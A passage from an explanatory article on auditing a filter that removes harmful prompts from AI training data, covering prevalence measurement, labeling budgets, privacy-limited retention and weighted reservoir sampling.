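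Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports are a poor substitute for measuring prevalence directly. Some people don't report content they went looking for.

Continuous measurement needs far more labels than an audit. For three policy areas, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, which lets it detect weekly changes of about 5 to 6.5% in prevalence. Pinterest can afford this because language models do most of the labeling, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. A team that filters training data rarely needs such precision. It needs to know whether the filter discards a tenth of the disguised requests or nine tenths, and it can find out with a few hundred labels.

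Some AI developers already have suitable data. Williams and colleagues replayed a uniform sample of real conversations at OpenAI, chosen regardless of what a classifier had flagged. People could label a sample like this and then check what a filter would have removed.

### What to keep and for how long

The audit's first step, logging every discard, conflicts with privacy. Discarded prompts are mostly ordinary conversations, and some contain medical details, names or confessions. A company that promised users it would delete their chats after a month can't keep them for a year for a possible filter audit.

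Protecting privacy is easier for Pinterest because it samples posts rather than private messages. Even so, its reviewers see content and metadata but not user identities, and it stores samples and labels in access-restricted tables for a limited time.

Its sampling method suggests a way to store much less. Weighted reservoir sampling picks a random sample from a stream without keeping the whole stream. As each item *j* arrives, the system draws a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1 and computes a key from it and the item's weight $w_j$:

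$$\kappa_j = -\frac{\log U_j}{w_j}$$

The sampler keeps the *m* items with the smallest keys. Once it holds *m* items, it drops the one with the largest key whenever an item with a smaller key arrives. Items with larger weights tend to get smaller keys, so they are more likely to stay. If all the weights are equal, the result is a simple random sample.

A training team could run this audit alongside its filter and store the text of only 500 discarded prompts. For the others, it could keep just the score, filter version and date, which is enough to count the discards in each band. People could label the 500 within days, remove personal details from the harmful ones and delete the rest.

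Once the team deletes the text, it can't search the other 8,635 discards for prompts similar to a missed one, or rescore them when a better guard becomes available. It can still run the search on new traffic, where common disguises will probably turn up again but rare ones may not. It therefore makes sense to label the sample and search the discards for similar prompts before the retention period ends.
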